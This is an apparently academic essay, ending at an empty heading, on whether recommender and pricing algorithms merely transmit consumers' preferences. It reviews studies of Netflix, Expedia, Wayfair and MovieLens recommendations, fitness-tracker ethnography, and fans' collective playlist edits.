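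Transmission has better support in economics than in philosophy. Suppose a shop sells 200 kettles, and looking at each one takes 25 cents' worth of a shopper's time and effort. The kettle that suits her best is worth $8 more to her than a passable one. If the kettles are in random order, she must look at about a hundred on average to find it, which takes about $25 worth of time and effort, so she sensibly settles for a passable one. A recommender that puts the best kettle among the first four lets her find it with at most a dollar's worth. It makes her taste easier to act on without changing it.

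In *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), researchers at the advertising company Criteo, build a recommender on this idea. They model shoppers as rational people with limited information and treat recommendation as adding the right items to the "awareness set", the products a shopper knows about. They tested the system on synthetic data. Even this system does more than pass on the shopper's wishes, because it combines the conflicting interests of shopper and retailer in a single measure of welfare.

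Comparing offers takes effort, even online. In *Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce*, Dinerstein, Einav and colleagues used browsing data from eBay to study retailers who sold identical goods. They estimated that these sellers had margins of around 10%, whereas competition should push margins towards zero if buyers could compare every offer without effort.

The search-cost argument compares what people choose with what they would have chosen if they had known about every item and its qualities. A recommender that helps a shopper find the kettle she would have picked from all 200 meets the test for difference-making agency, because it changed the outcome, but it also satisfies transmission. To refute transmission for a particular system, a researcher would have to show that the system led people away from what they would have chosen with full information, or that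 it changed what they wanted.

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) provides the best evidence on how well algorithms match consumers with products. For two years, the furniture retailer Wayfair randomly assigned 9 million consumers to see either rankings based on their browsing or a list of bestsellers. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. People usually return things that do not suit them, so the lower return rate suggests better matches.

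Korganbekova and Zuber also retrained the ranking program on only the latest seven days of each person's browsing, to imitate a privacy rule in Apple's Safari browser. The program's predictive accuracy fell by nearly half. In a simulation of how customers would respond, their average benefit fell from $25 to $20. This is what we would expect if the program helps people by using information about their tastes. But the experiment compared one algorithmic ranking with another, so it can't establish that customers bought what they would have chosen with full information. (Zuber worked at Wayfair, which gave the study access to the program itself.)

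A ranking can also help customers without being neutral between them and the shop. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied an experiment in which a large online retailer replaced bestseller lists with personalised rankings. They inferred from the data that the retailer's program gave some weight to profitability. Consumer surplus, the value of purchases to buyers beyond what they pay, still rose substantially. Customers also searched more than before, perhaps because the products they saw made further searching worthwhile. Greminger (2022) similarly finds that revenue-maximising rankings can benefit consumers and leave them only somewhat worse off than rankings designed purely for their welfare. These results support the economic case for recommenders but count against strict transmission, because the shop's interests affect the order.

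A more basic difficulty is that people's wishes may not determine an order at all. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) examines Google's claim to provide the most relevant results neutrally. On his definition, a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if no other value affects its ranking. But relevance has several dimensions. One page may explain in detail how hurricanes form, while another says little about that but covers Hurricane Katrina, which far more people discuss. Someone has to decide how much popularity should count against detail, because the aim of relevance does not settle it.

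Phillips-Brown accepts that the searcher's purpose sometimes fixes the weights, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose that does so. Choosing at random does not restore neutrality either, because different random methods can favour different people. If two Democrats and four Republicans are running for president, a newspaper that picks one of the six at random to interview will probably pick a Republican. If it first picks a party at random and then a candidate from that party, each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican.

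Similarly, the sixty undecided shoppers in the kettle shop have no preference for the program to pass on, so any order in which it lists the kettles influences the outcome.

Phillips-Brown's distinction between complementing and overriding an aim allows a more modest version of transmission. An outside value complements relevance when it settles an order that relevance leaves open, which is unavoidable. It overrides relevance when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. The European Union found that Google had done this for its own shopping service and fined the company €2.42 billion. A defender of transmission could say that a good recommender never overrides a definite preference. That claim can be tested on a particular system, and it will hold for only some systems.

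### When better information moves prices

Even a tool that only informs people can have large effects on a market. In *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025) model a person's benefit from an item as a combination of general quality and individual fit. A public ranking reveals quality, while a personalised recommendation reveals both quality and fit. The value of rankings and recommendations depends on whether the items can run out.

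Suppose two holiday cottages have the same rent and each has room for one guest. Everyone would rate cottage A at 8 points for quality and cottage B at 6. Ben would get 5 extra points from A's layout and 1 from B's, while Ann would get 1 from A's and 5 from B's. Ben and Ann are equally likely to choose first.

| What the guests know | Average combined benefit |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the cottages | 20 |
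| Which cottage has the higher quality | 20 |
| Quality and personal fit | 24 |

With the public ranking, whoever chooses first takes A, which only changes who gets the better cottage. If Ann and Ben have information about fit instead, Ann chooses B and Ben chooses A regardless of who goes first, and both are happy with the result even though nobody's tastes have changed.

Besbes and colleagues then let sellers set prices. If there are at least as many customers as items, sellers can raise prices and take essentially all the gain from better information. If there are more items than customers, competition holds prices down and customers keep the gain. So the same honest recommender could help guests in a quiet season but mainly benefit the cottages' owners in a busy one.

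How a platform arranges search results can also affect prices. In a study of hotel searches on Expedia, Kaye gives the example of two Elvis-themed hotels that are close substitutes. Listing them together increases price competition between them but makes customers less likely to book anything on the platform. The platform has to list them either together or apart, and both layouts are accurate.

In pricing, the case for neutrality is that an algorithm only passes on market conditions, responding to the same supply and demand as a manager would, but faster. Suppose a wet week doubles the demand for umbrellas and stocks run low. A manager who reviews prices once a month will miss the change, while a program can raise the price the same day. On this argument, the rain and the short supply cause the higher price, and the program only removes a delay. It would count against the argument if two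 markets with the same costs, customers and rivals settled at different prices because their sellers used different programs.

An algorithm can lead to considerably higher prices even when supply and demand stay the same. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2017) randomly varied the prices that a large digital firm charged and used machine learning to estimate demand. They found that the firm had "unexercised market power" and could increase its profits by 55% by raising its price. Personalised prices would add another 19% to its expected profits. Customers had already been willing to pay more, so in one sense the software only made the price reflect existing demand. But customers had benefited while the firm didn't know this. As Dubé and Misra describe it, the experiment revealed the firm's power to charge more, which directly affected what customers could be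 asked to pay.

### A powerful tool is still somebody's tool

The argument from attribution survives most of these objections. A crane can lift a ten-tonne beam that no builder could move, but we don't conclude that the crane built the house. Likewise, if the manager of the kettle shop chose to put A first and this shifted sixty sales, the manager shifted sixty sales. An experiment that found a larger effect would show that the manager had a more powerful tool. Proof that an algorithm influences sales establishes that it has difference-making agency, which is compatible with the argument from attribution however large the influence is.

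Pitt and Heyndels both attribute responsibility to people, although they disagree about whether technology can embody values. Pitt holds that machines don't make anyone do anything, and worries that people who see values in technology will blame it for their own choices. Heyndels thinks technology can embody values and that its human creators are responsible for them.

Miller observes that the worry about evading responsibility "cuts both ways", because arms companies also evade it by saying that they only supply neutral tools. Technology companies can use transmission in the same way. In December 2016, as Phillips-Brown recounts, the top Google result for the question of whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page denying it. A spokesperson said that such results did not mean Google endorsed the views in them, since algorithms calculated each page's relevance from hundreds of factors.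 If attribution is right, this is a poor excuse. Google had chosen to rank by relevance alone, and it later changed its results so that the page no longer appeared. (American courts have their own "neutral tools" test for when a website is liable for what its users do.)

Harmful results are harder to attribute to people when nobody intended them. Heyndels discusses an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and argues that designers can be at fault for their ignorance even if nobody wanted such a result. That is reasonable for a camera, since HP could have found the problem by testing it on a few more people. It is less clear what a shop should have foreseen when its pricing program reacts to rivals' programs that the shop has never seen. If the owner's decision to switch the program on is always enough to attribute the result to the owner, no evidence could count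 against that attribution. Evidence can bear on it only if attribution requires more, such as that the owner chose the result, authorised it or could reasonably have prevented it.

The three claims are largely independent. A general-purpose sorting program may have no built-in priorities, as value neutrality requires, but a shop can still use it to put the worst kettle first, which violates transmission. Conversely, a recommender designed to serve customers' tastes can satisfy transmission and still embody a value. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two of Pitt's critics, similarly argue that sea dikes embody safety because their purpose is to keep people safe.

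Attribution can be true even when the other two claims are false, as when a shop deliberately designs its ranking to hide good products. If attribution is false, whether value neutrality is also false depends on the reason. If a harmful price was an accident that no owner could have prevented, the program may still have no values. But if the program had set the price to serve an aim of its own, it would have endorsed a state of affairs in Pitt's sense, and value neutrality would be false as well.

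## How do algorithms shape consumers' experience, and how do people respond?

Two people can buy the same running shoes at the same price and have quite different experiences running in them if one uses an app that ranks her against her friends and the other doesn't. Marketing researchers call this consumer experience, which Puntoni and colleagues describe as a person's interactions with a company, with emotional, cognitive, behavioural, sensory and social dimensions. It is harder to measure than sales, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, observation and individual cases.

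### What a fitness tracker counts

Kaliyamurthy and Schau (2025), in *How Algorithms Constrain Consumer Experience*, carried out an ethnography, a close study of how people live and what they make of it, among users of fitness-tracking software. They combined several methods and wanted to explain how algorithms limit experience systematically, rather than through occasional faults. They trace the limits to three "logics":

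- Legibility concerns what the software registers as input.
- Visibility concerns what it represents in its output.
- Legitimacy concerns the norms built into those choices, and so what the software treats as proper activity.

Suppose a woman called Maya wears a wristband that counts steps from the swing of her arm. The app's daily target is 8,000 steps. She takes 5,000 steps at work, then another 4,000 pushing her daughter to the park and back in a pram. Her hands stay on the handle, so the wristband registers only 500 of those. The software has no record of the other 3,500 and cannot recover them later.

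That evening the app shows 5,500 steps. A friend in Maya's step challenge sees the same number, which puts Maya last. The wristband also recorded her heart rate, which rose as she pushed the pram uphill. The climb was therefore legible in the data, but it isn't visible on the summary screen, which leaves out heart rate.

The app ends Maya's twelve-day streak because she missed the target. Better sensors would have saved the streak, but the target would still be based on the assumption that more steps are better and that every day is a day for exercise. If Maya had stayed at home to rest a sore knee, the app would have recorded a failure even with an accurate count.

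Kaliyamurthy and Schau found that people respond to such limits with four kinds of work. They do cognitive work to think through what the software can't do, practical work to accommodate it, relational work to clear up misrepresentations, and affective work to cope when the software treats what they do as illegitimate. Maya has to figure out why her count is low, move the band to her ankle, explain to her friend that she did go for a walk, and talk herself out of feeling lazy on a day when she took 9,000 steps. Her case suggests that a single gap in what the software registers can lead to all four.

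Kaliyamurthy and Schau argue that this corrects research that treats consumer experience as passive and mostly emotional. It may also explain why companies overlook the problem. Once Maya has moved the band to her ankle, she appears in the company's records as a satisfied customer who meets her target.

The same features can make exercise more enjoyable. Sociology Lens' *If it's not on Strava it doesn't matter* describes a study of runners who posted their runs on Strava, a social network for athletes, and received comments and "kudos" (likes). Runs that would have been cold, dark and solitary became social and rewarding because the runners looked forward to the response. Couture, in an ethnography of Strava, also describes motivation, entertainment and stronger social ties alongside self-surveillance. Slaker (2023), in a dissertation on race and self-tracking, found that the tools could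 reproduce whiteness as the norm but also help displace it.

Kaliyamurthy and Schau say their framework lets consumer researchers account for "the agency of IT". They found difference-making agency, since a different sensor or screen would have given Maya a different day. A fixed rule for counting steps and a fixed target would have been enough to produce her day, without software that learns. The legitimacy logic is evidence against value neutrality, because the target embodies a view of good exercise before Maya starts walking. It does not affect attribution, since people at the company presumably chose the target.

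Ethnography is a good way to learn how a tracker's limits work and what they feel like, because people can explain why they moved a wristband. It is poorly suited to measuring how many people have the problem, and it can't show how the same people would have felt with another design. To test this, a company could hide the step count from a random half of its users and ask both halves how much they enjoyed their walks. A study of current users can also easily miss the people who minded the limits most, because they may have stopped wearing trackers.

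### Served or exploited, understood or misunderstood

Puntoni and colleagues cover a much wider range of products. They start from four things AI systems do (gather data, predict, carry out tasks and communicate) and pair each with an experience that can go well or badly.

| Experience | What the consumer does | Benefit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data capture | Gives data to the system, knowingly or not | Feels served | Feels exploited |
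| Classification | Receives personalised predictions | Feels understood | Feels misunderstood |
| Delegation | Lets the system perform some tasks | Feels empowered | Feels replaced |
| Social | Communicates with the system | Feels connected | Feels alienated |

Their classification example is a Spotify user whose weekly recommendations filled up with covers of anime songs after he listened to a few. He was also still getting rock, which he had given up years earlier. Marking the songs as unwanted didn't work. Much of his frustration came from being unable to correct the mistake, so better predictions would only partly relieve it.

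People often take a recommendation as a sign of what kind of person the company thinks they are, which can be pleasant. Puntoni and colleagues cite research in which recommendations were more persuasive when the label referred to "people who like this" than to similar items. A shop could therefore change how a customer experiences a recommendation by changing only the label.

One of the data capture cases shows a limit of relying on what consumers report. A German customer asked Amazon for his own data and received transcripts of voice commands to Alexa, the company's voice assistant, although he owned no Alexa device. He took them to a magazine, whose staff found they could use them to follow a stranger's private life. Amazon had violated the stranger's privacy, but he didn't know, so he had no experience of exploitation to report.

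The software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card's algorithm had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. His anger is good evidence of how the decision felt, but establishing that the algorithm used his wife's gender would require comparing many similar applicants.

People sometimes respond better to an algorithm than to a human. According to USC Marshall's *Research* (2024), the marketing researcher Nofar Duani found that consumers felt less judged and exploited when an algorithm, rather than a person, charged people different prices, though not in every pricing situation. Using an algorithm could therefore make customers feel better about price differences that remain just as large.

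### Three ways to narrow experience

Valenzuela and colleagues (2024), in *How artificial intelligence constrains the human experience*, accept that AI can widen people's experience but focus on how AI narrows it. They propose three mechanisms: agency transference, parametric reductionism and regulated expression.

Agency transference means that decisions pass from people to software. A recommender that relies on past behaviour mostly shows people more of what they have already chosen, so they make fewer lucky discoveries. *In Support of Serendipity*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the co-authors, contrasts this with a bookshop, where a reader may pick up a book from the central table that is unrelated to anything she has read before.

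The contrast slightly overstates the bookshop's advantage. Somebody chose the books on the table, often to increase sales, and every visitor sees the same ones. A recommender could surprise people more than the table does if its designers gave enough weight to variety. Finding out whether recommenders usually narrow people's choices requires studying those choices.

People can lose agency without the software gaining it, though the phrase "agency transference" also suggests that the software gains whatever they lose. A shopper who sees five kettles instead of 200 has fewer options, but a fire that destroyed most of the shop's stock would also reduce her options without taking over her capacity to choose.

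*AI may boost business efficiencies*, from Esade, the business school where Ana Valenzuela teaches, extends the first mechanism to the loss of skills, which it compares to most people losing the ability to spin cotton after the Industrial Revolution. It mentions smartphone research in which younger people had lower emotional intelligence and social competence than middle-aged and older people. This is weak evidence that technology erodes social skills, because people may become more socially competent with age.

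Parametric reductionism means describing a person by a limited set of variables. Esade's example is a drinker who wants to quit and keeps receiving offers based on what he used to buy. The prediction that he will buy may well be correct, but his purchase history doesn't show that he wants to quit. A system designed around his ideal preferences, meaning what he wishes he wanted, could help him. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a study in which people who received content matched to their ideal preferences found it more helpful and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

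In the third mechanism, regulated expression, people change how they communicate with AI. They tell a chatbot less than they would tell a person, and they modify their language, either to protect their privacy or to make themselves understood. George Washington University School of Business' *How AI can change human decision making (for better or worse)* (2024) points out that this could also affect the software. If developers train language models on this guarded, simplified text, the models' output may shift towards it, which would create a feedback loop in how people talk.

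Valenzuela and colleagues identify ways algorithms could narrow consumers' experience, which helps researchers decide what to study, but they don't estimate how much narrower it has become on balance. A person who discovers Nigerian funk through a streaming service and never browses a record shop again has both gained and lost something, and we can't determine from the three mechanisms alone whether the gain or the loss is larger.

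### Bargaining with a shopping platform

Many people push back against these limits, which weakens the case for algorithmic domination. *Algorithmic flexibility and everyday resistance on e-commerce platforms* (Wang, 2026) draws on 27 interviews and three focus groups with users of shopping platforms, where an algorithm's output can directly affect people's finances. Wang argues that other researchers have overstated how far algorithms control users and neglected how users resist.

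Wang's main idea is "algorithmic flexibility". A program's output depends on its input, so users can influence the output by changing their behaviour. Suppose a shop sends a $5 coupon to anyone who leaves a kettle in the basket for two days. The shop intends the coupon for hesitant customers, but a customer who has already decided to buy can leave the kettle there and wait. She can discover this without seeing the code, just by noticing that it worked last time.

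Most of the resistance that Wang describes is mundane and self-interested, and people often do it alone. The customer with the coupon, for example, saved $5 but didn't change anything for other people. *Resisting by being invisible* (2026) is about similarly subtle practices on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It draws on the work of the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how people with little power resist without open confrontation.

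It is often hard to know whether such tactics work. The South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese traveller called Lan, who wrote online that she was not going on her trip because flights were too expensive. She named four booking platforms and threatened to uninstall them all. Five days later, the fare she wanted had fallen from 1,200 yuan to less than half that. The platforms may have responded to her post, but air fares change all the time, and Lan couldn't know what the price would have been without it. The platforms did not comment.

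A business academic quoted by Singapore Management University expects such tactics to have little long-term effect on pricing. A platform may offer more incentives to a user who seems to be losing interest, but its general pricing strategy stays the same. Regulators can do more to change that strategy. In January 2026, Chinese agencies issued rules against using customers' data to charge them different prices for the same goods (Sixth Tone, *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More*, 2026).

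Interviews like Wang's can reveal tactics that don't show up in a platform's records, where a customer pretending to hesitate looks the same as one who really is hesitating. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common these tactics are. They also can't show how much money the tactics save, because the interviewees are in the same position as Lan.

### What sixty playlists can do

Consumers acting together can achieve things that one shopper can't. For example, fans work to push their favourites up streaming charts. *Ephemeral visibility and externally visible production* (2025) calls this "data work" and notes that the rankings themselves motivate it. A streaming service may not mind if fans play a song all night to raise its ranking.

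Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, measured how far a new artist's fans could sway a music recommender in the artist's favor by editing their own playlists. In their data, 80% of recommendations went to 10% of artists. Musicians have protested in other ways, and more than 28,000 artists signed a campaign called "Justice at Spotify".

In automatic playlist continuation, software recommends songs to follow a playlist. It represents each song as a list of numbers and combines the lists for the playlist's songs into one list for the whole playlist. It then scores every other song by how well its numbers match the playlist's, and recommends the highest-scoring songs. During training, it learns to give high scores to songs that often follow similar playlists in the data.

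Fans can take advantage of the cut-off at the end of this process. If the service recommends only the ten highest-ranked songs, fans who scatter a new song across unrelated playlists may raise it from 500th to 50th in many of them without gaining any recommendations. They do better to concentrate on places where it can reach the top ten.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner devised two strategies in which each fan adds the same new song once to a playlist and changes nothing else, so the playlist stays pleasant to listen to.

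- In the first, the fans pool their playlists and find the song that occurs in most of them. They insert the new song just before it, then repeat the process with the playlists that are left. This concentrates their effort on similar musical contexts.
- In the second, each fan finds the least popular song in the playlist and puts the new song right after it. Close to half the tracks in the data occur only once. If an obscure track appears in nobody else's playlist, the fan has supplied all the direct evidence about what comes after it.

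The first strategy requires only the fans' own playlists. The second requires estimates of how popular songs are overall, which fans could get from public playlists or streaming counts.

To compare strategies, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner divided the fans' gain by their effort. If the fans control a share α of the playlists and S(α) is the share of all playlists for which the software then recommends the song, the amplification is

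(S(α) − S(0)) / α.

The song was new, so S(0) was zero. An amplification of 1 means the song's share of recommendations equals its share of the training playlists, and a higher value means the fans have disproportionate influence.

The test used a public version of the streaming service Deezer's recommender, trained on a million Spotify playlists. Placing a song in as few as 60 playlists could achieve an amplification of up to 25, about 40 times that of an average song that was equally rare in the data. The gain came from choosing the song's position carefully, since putting it at the same fixed position in every playlist hardly worked.

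The absolute effect was still small. Sixty playlists are about 0.006% of a million, and 25 times that is 0.15%, so the software would recommend the song for about 15 playlists in every 10,000. That could matter a lot to an unknown singer, but most listeners would not notice.

Other listeners lost little. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced a song that would have been relevant. The losses were spread across artists of varying popularity and did not fall mainly on any one competitor. But the number of recommendations is fixed, so if every artist's fans used the method, many of their efforts would cancel out.

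Because this was a simulation, the researchers could compare the same software with and without the fans' edits. Lan had no such comparison. But the simulation included no attempt by Deezer to stop the fans. A real service might notice the pattern and discount those playlists, or it might leave the fans alone because they keep listening.

Workers who resist algorithmic management may inadvertently help a company improve its system. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026) examines this possibility in food delivery, using interviews with 37 platform managers.

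### Does resistance count against algorithmic agency?

Successful resistance shows that neither an algorithm nor the company that runs it has complete control over what people do. It does not show that the algorithm has less agency, because an agent can have limited control. For example, a shop assistant whom customers can talk into a discount has limited control over the price but is still an agent.

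Algorithms can have difference-making agency even when people resist them. People wouldn't usually bother to get around something that made no difference to them, though they can be wrong about whether it does, as Lan may have been. But drivers also swerve to avoid speed bumps, so we can't infer from people's resistance to a thing whether it has aims.

The playlist experiment supports the claim that some recommenders have adaptive agency. Given the same playlist, the software recommended the new song only after training on the fans' edits, though nobody wrote a rule to promote it. The fans succeeded because the system learns from data, and they could not have influenced an alphabetical list by editing playlists.

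Still, people can sometimes manipulate software that doesn't learn. In the kettle shop that puts yesterday's best-seller first, if A is at the top on Monday and 31 of the 60 undecided shoppers agree to buy B anyway, B sells 51 and A sells 49. So B goes to the top on Tuesday and stays there, although the rule has not changed. To show adaptive agency, a researcher has to check both whether the manipulation worked and how the system responded.

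The fans fit easily into the neutral-tool view because they used the recommender for a purpose, which was to get listeners to hear a song. The artists whose songs lost their places are harder to fit in. Deezer's engineers wouldn't have chosen those artists, and the fans wouldn't have known who they were. Which songs dropped out depended on how the model had learned to score them, so if their loss is somebody's act, it must be because somebody started the process, not because anybody picked them.

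## Do recommendations change what people choose, or what they want?

Suppose a streaming service recommends a Danish crime series to Nora and she watches it. The recommendation probably changed what she chose, since she might otherwise have watched a quiz show. It may not have changed what she wants, because she may have liked Danish crime series for years and not known about this one. The transmission claim, that algorithms pass on preferences people already have, can still be true if the series suits a taste Nora already had, but not if the service gave her that taste.

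### Two million Netflix viewers

Even the effect on choices is hard to measure, because a good service recommends what people would like anyway. *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement* (Lee and Johar, 2025) cites a 2015 figure that people discover over 80% of what they watch on Netflix through its recommendations. But that figure doesn't show what they would have watched if the page had looked different.

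Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to find out. They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. In their model, each user watches at most one title a day, and a title's appeal to a user has three parts:

appeal = fit with the user's taste + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

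The model infers a user's taste from what they have watched. The size of the bonus depends on the title and its place on the page, such as the large billboard at the top or one of the 25 most prominent positions.

To estimate the bonus, Zielnicki and colleagues needed to compare users with the same taste who did and did not see a title on their home page. Netflix's software creates such cases because it shows some titles partly at random to test how people respond. The researchers assume that once they account for all the data the software had about a user, the remaining differences in what people saw are due to chance.

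The researchers checked the model against an experiment. Netflix took eight groups of about a million users each and, for five weeks, showed each group more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the rest. The researchers then measured how viewing shifted. If scripted series lose 100 viewings and a baking show gains 8 of them, for example, the "diversion ratio" from the series to the show is 8%. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with those in the experiment, which is good for a catalogue of this size.

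Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. Engagement here means the probability that a user watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
| --- | --- |
| Random titles | −16% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% |

Matrix factorisation describes each viewer and title by a short list of numbers and recommends the titles that best match the viewer. Netflix relied on this approach about ten years earlier. The comparison used a basic, untuned version, so the 4% may overstate how much Netflix's recommendations have improved since then.

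A loss of only 16% is compatible with the claim that over 80% of viewing starts with a recommendation. Under the random system, Netflix would still fill the page with titles, and people would watch some of them because they were there. Users could also search for a programme by name or carry on with a series from the "continue watching" row, which the simulation did not change. Much of the viewing that starts with a recommendation would apparently have happened in some form anyway.

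No group of users received random recommendations, so the 16% is the model's estimate. The experiment that supports the model changed the page only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and a completely random page would be a far bigger change. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger, since users would come to trust the recommendations less.

### Why tripling a small chance adds so little

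The study's analysis of individual titles is its most useful part for assessing the transmission claim. Zielnicki and colleagues compared users to whom Netflix recommended a title with an average user who did not get the recommendation, and asked why the first group was so much more likely to watch it.

This example of the calculation uses an invented film and round numbers close to the study's results. The table shows how many people in every thousand watch the film on a given day.

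| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Users the software picked | 16 | 30 |

The gap to explain is between the 30 and the 1, or 29 viewers per thousand. It has three components:

- Selection accounts for 15, because the users whom the software picked would have watched more often even without the recommendation (16 − 1).
- The exposure effect accounts for 2, which is what the recommendation adds among average users (3 − 1).
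- The targeting effect accounts for the other 12. The recommendation adds 14 viewers among the users the software picked (30 − 16), which is 12 more than it adds among average users.

In the study itself, selection made up 51.3% of the gap, targeting 41.9% and exposure 6.8%. Exposure roughly triples the average user's chance of watching a title, but with thousands of titles to choose from, that chance is still tiny, rising for example from one in a thousand to three in a thousand.

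Zielnicki and colleagues add selection to targeting and conclude that 93% of the gap comes from finding the right users. That is a sensible way to judge a recommender, but to judge transmission it makes more sense to add exposure to targeting, because those are the viewings that would not have happened without the recommendation. Together they account for nearly half of the gap.

Defenders of the neutral-tool view can point out that the other half was there before Netflix recommended anything. They can also attribute much of the targeting effect to users' existing tastes. The model gives a recommended title the same bonus for every user, and the bonus works roughly like a multiplier when the chance of watching is small. Doubling a chance of 16 in a thousand adds 16 viewers per thousand users, while doubling a chance of one in a thousand adds only one. On this account, a recommendation has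 more effect on people who already lean towards a title. But because the model assumes an equal bonus, it cannot show whether some users are easier to persuade than others.

Defenders of the agentic-algorithm view can point to the half of the gap that depends on the recommendation, and can add that a different algorithm would divide the gap differently. With matrix factorisation, the three components are close to equal. They can also question whether selection measures a taste that Netflix did not influence, because the model infers taste from past viewing, which past recommendations affected. If Nora watched three dating shows last month because Netflix put them in her top row, the model treats her this month as someone who likes dating shows.

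Targeting helps moderately popular titles most, which appeal to a sizeable but particular group. The biggest hits suit almost everyone, so it matters less whom the software recommends them to, and the least popular titles may be too obscure to target well. Children's programmes gain more from targeting than other programmes do.

Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. The model's agreement with the experiment is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the study. The authors say that users who stay with a service longer should generally be better off, but they make no precise claim about welfare. Engagement also includes viewing that people did not intend, such as watching until one after planning to go to bed at ten.

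### A hotel's place in the list

Online travel agents have run cleaner experiments on choices, because shuffling a list of hotels is easier than redesigning a home page for millions of viewers. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed an Expedia experiment that showed some customers hotels in the usual order of relevance and others the hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months.

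In the random lists, hotels near the top got more clicks. But once a customer had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether she booked it. For example, a hotel might get 100 clicks and 5 bookings in first place, but 40 clicks and 2 bookings in tenth. It gets fewer bookings in tenth place because fewer people click on it, but 5% of those who click still book.

In Expedia's usual lists, hotels lower down were also less likely to be booked once clicked. Ursu attributes the difference to the ranking software, which puts the hotels that suit customers best at the top. An analyst who had only these lists would have mistaken some of the hotels' appeal for an effect of position. Zielnicki and colleagues had to work around the same problem at Netflix.

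Customers might click more on hotels near the top of a list because they assume those hotels are better, or because looking further down takes effort. Ursu separated these explanations using advertisements for discounted hotels whose names customers could not see. The advertisements appeared at certain places in the list and pushed the hotels below them down, so the fifth named hotel might appear sixth on the page, though nothing else about it had changed. Customers clicked less often on hotels that were pushed down, which suggests that effort matters. Ursu estimates the average effect of position at $2.64, whereas earlier studies without experimental data had produced figures as high as $35.

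These results fit a modest version of transmission. The order of the list affects which hotels customers look at, and they then judge those hotels by their own standards. Customers still book different hotels when the order changes, so the list has difference-making agency, but nothing here suggests that anyone came to want a different kind of hotel. However, people who scroll down to tenth place may be more determined to book than people who click on the first hotel they see, which could hide a small effect of position on bookings after the click.

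Ursu also simulated a list that put the hotels with the highest estimated value to customers first. This list nearly doubled customers' benefit, an average gain of $28.69 per customer. At least 40% of that gain came from reduced effort. Expedia's bookings rose by at least 2.55% in the simulation, so the company also had a reason to offer this list.

Greminger also used Expedia's experimental rankings and found that cheaper and more desirable hotels gain more from a higher position. The targeting effect at Netflix is similar, in that items gain more from prominence when people are already inclined to like them.

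*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* reports a retail experiment, which Zielnicki and colleagues identify as Wayfair's, where customers made more purchases when they saw personalised lists instead of bestsellers. The sales figures would look the same whether the lists helped customers find what they already wanted or changed their tastes. A customer who bought a green velvet sofa may have wanted one all along, or she may have had no interest in velvet until she had seen it on every page for a week.

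### What film watchers expected to like

To better measure what people want, researchers have to ask them what they think as well as record what they do. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, using MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. Users rate films they have seen, and the site predicts what they will think of others. Its operators don't sell subscriptions or films, so they have little reason to recommend anything users won't enjoy.

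The researchers took the 750 unwatched films that the site expected each user to like most and split them into three sets of 250. They went down the list three films at a time and assigned one at random to each set, so that the sets were equally promising:

- The site did not recommend the control films or ask about them.
- It asked the user about some of the exposure-only films in a survey, with the title and poster but no predicted rating.
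- It asked about some of the recommended films too, and also put them among the eight "top picks" on the user's home page.

The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months. On each visit, they were asked in a survey how much they expected to like ten films and how sure they were.

By the researchers' stricter measure, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure in the survey added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added another 1.8, for a total of 3.2%. By a looser measure, which counted any film a user rated during the study, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation another 1.3. On both measures, recommendation therefore does more than bring a film to people's notice, but the size of its effect relative to exposure depends heavily on the measure.

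Some of the extra viewing of recommended films, compared with exposure-only films, may come from convenience rather than information. Recommended films appear among the top picks, where people go to choose something to watch, next to a link for more details, while exposure-only films appear among survey questions with nothing to click on.

The evidence about beliefs is weaker than the evidence about viewing. On average, recommendations did not make users surer of their expectations or move those expectations towards the site's predictions. They did both only for users who had been very unsure beforehand. Even for the most uncertain users, the estimated drop in uncertainty was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Aridor and colleagues note that their test is conservative, because users whom a recommendation convinced to watch a film could no longer report what they expected of it.

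Recommendations also made users more likely to open a film's details page, raising the chance by 4.5 percentage points from 1.2%. Exposure in the survey had no such effect. Users who read the page became more certain, and their expectations moved closer to the site's prediction. But they had chosen to read it, so they may have differed from users who didn't.

*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the experiment, concludes that recommendations work more by informing people than by making them consider additional films, particularly for less experienced users. If this is right, it supports transmission, because the recommender mainly gives people a reasonable guess about which films suit their existing tastes.

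That defence requires the company to guess honestly. Aridor and colleagues point out that if people treat recommendations as information, a company can also use them to steer people towards whatever earns it more money.

### Ratings that were wrong

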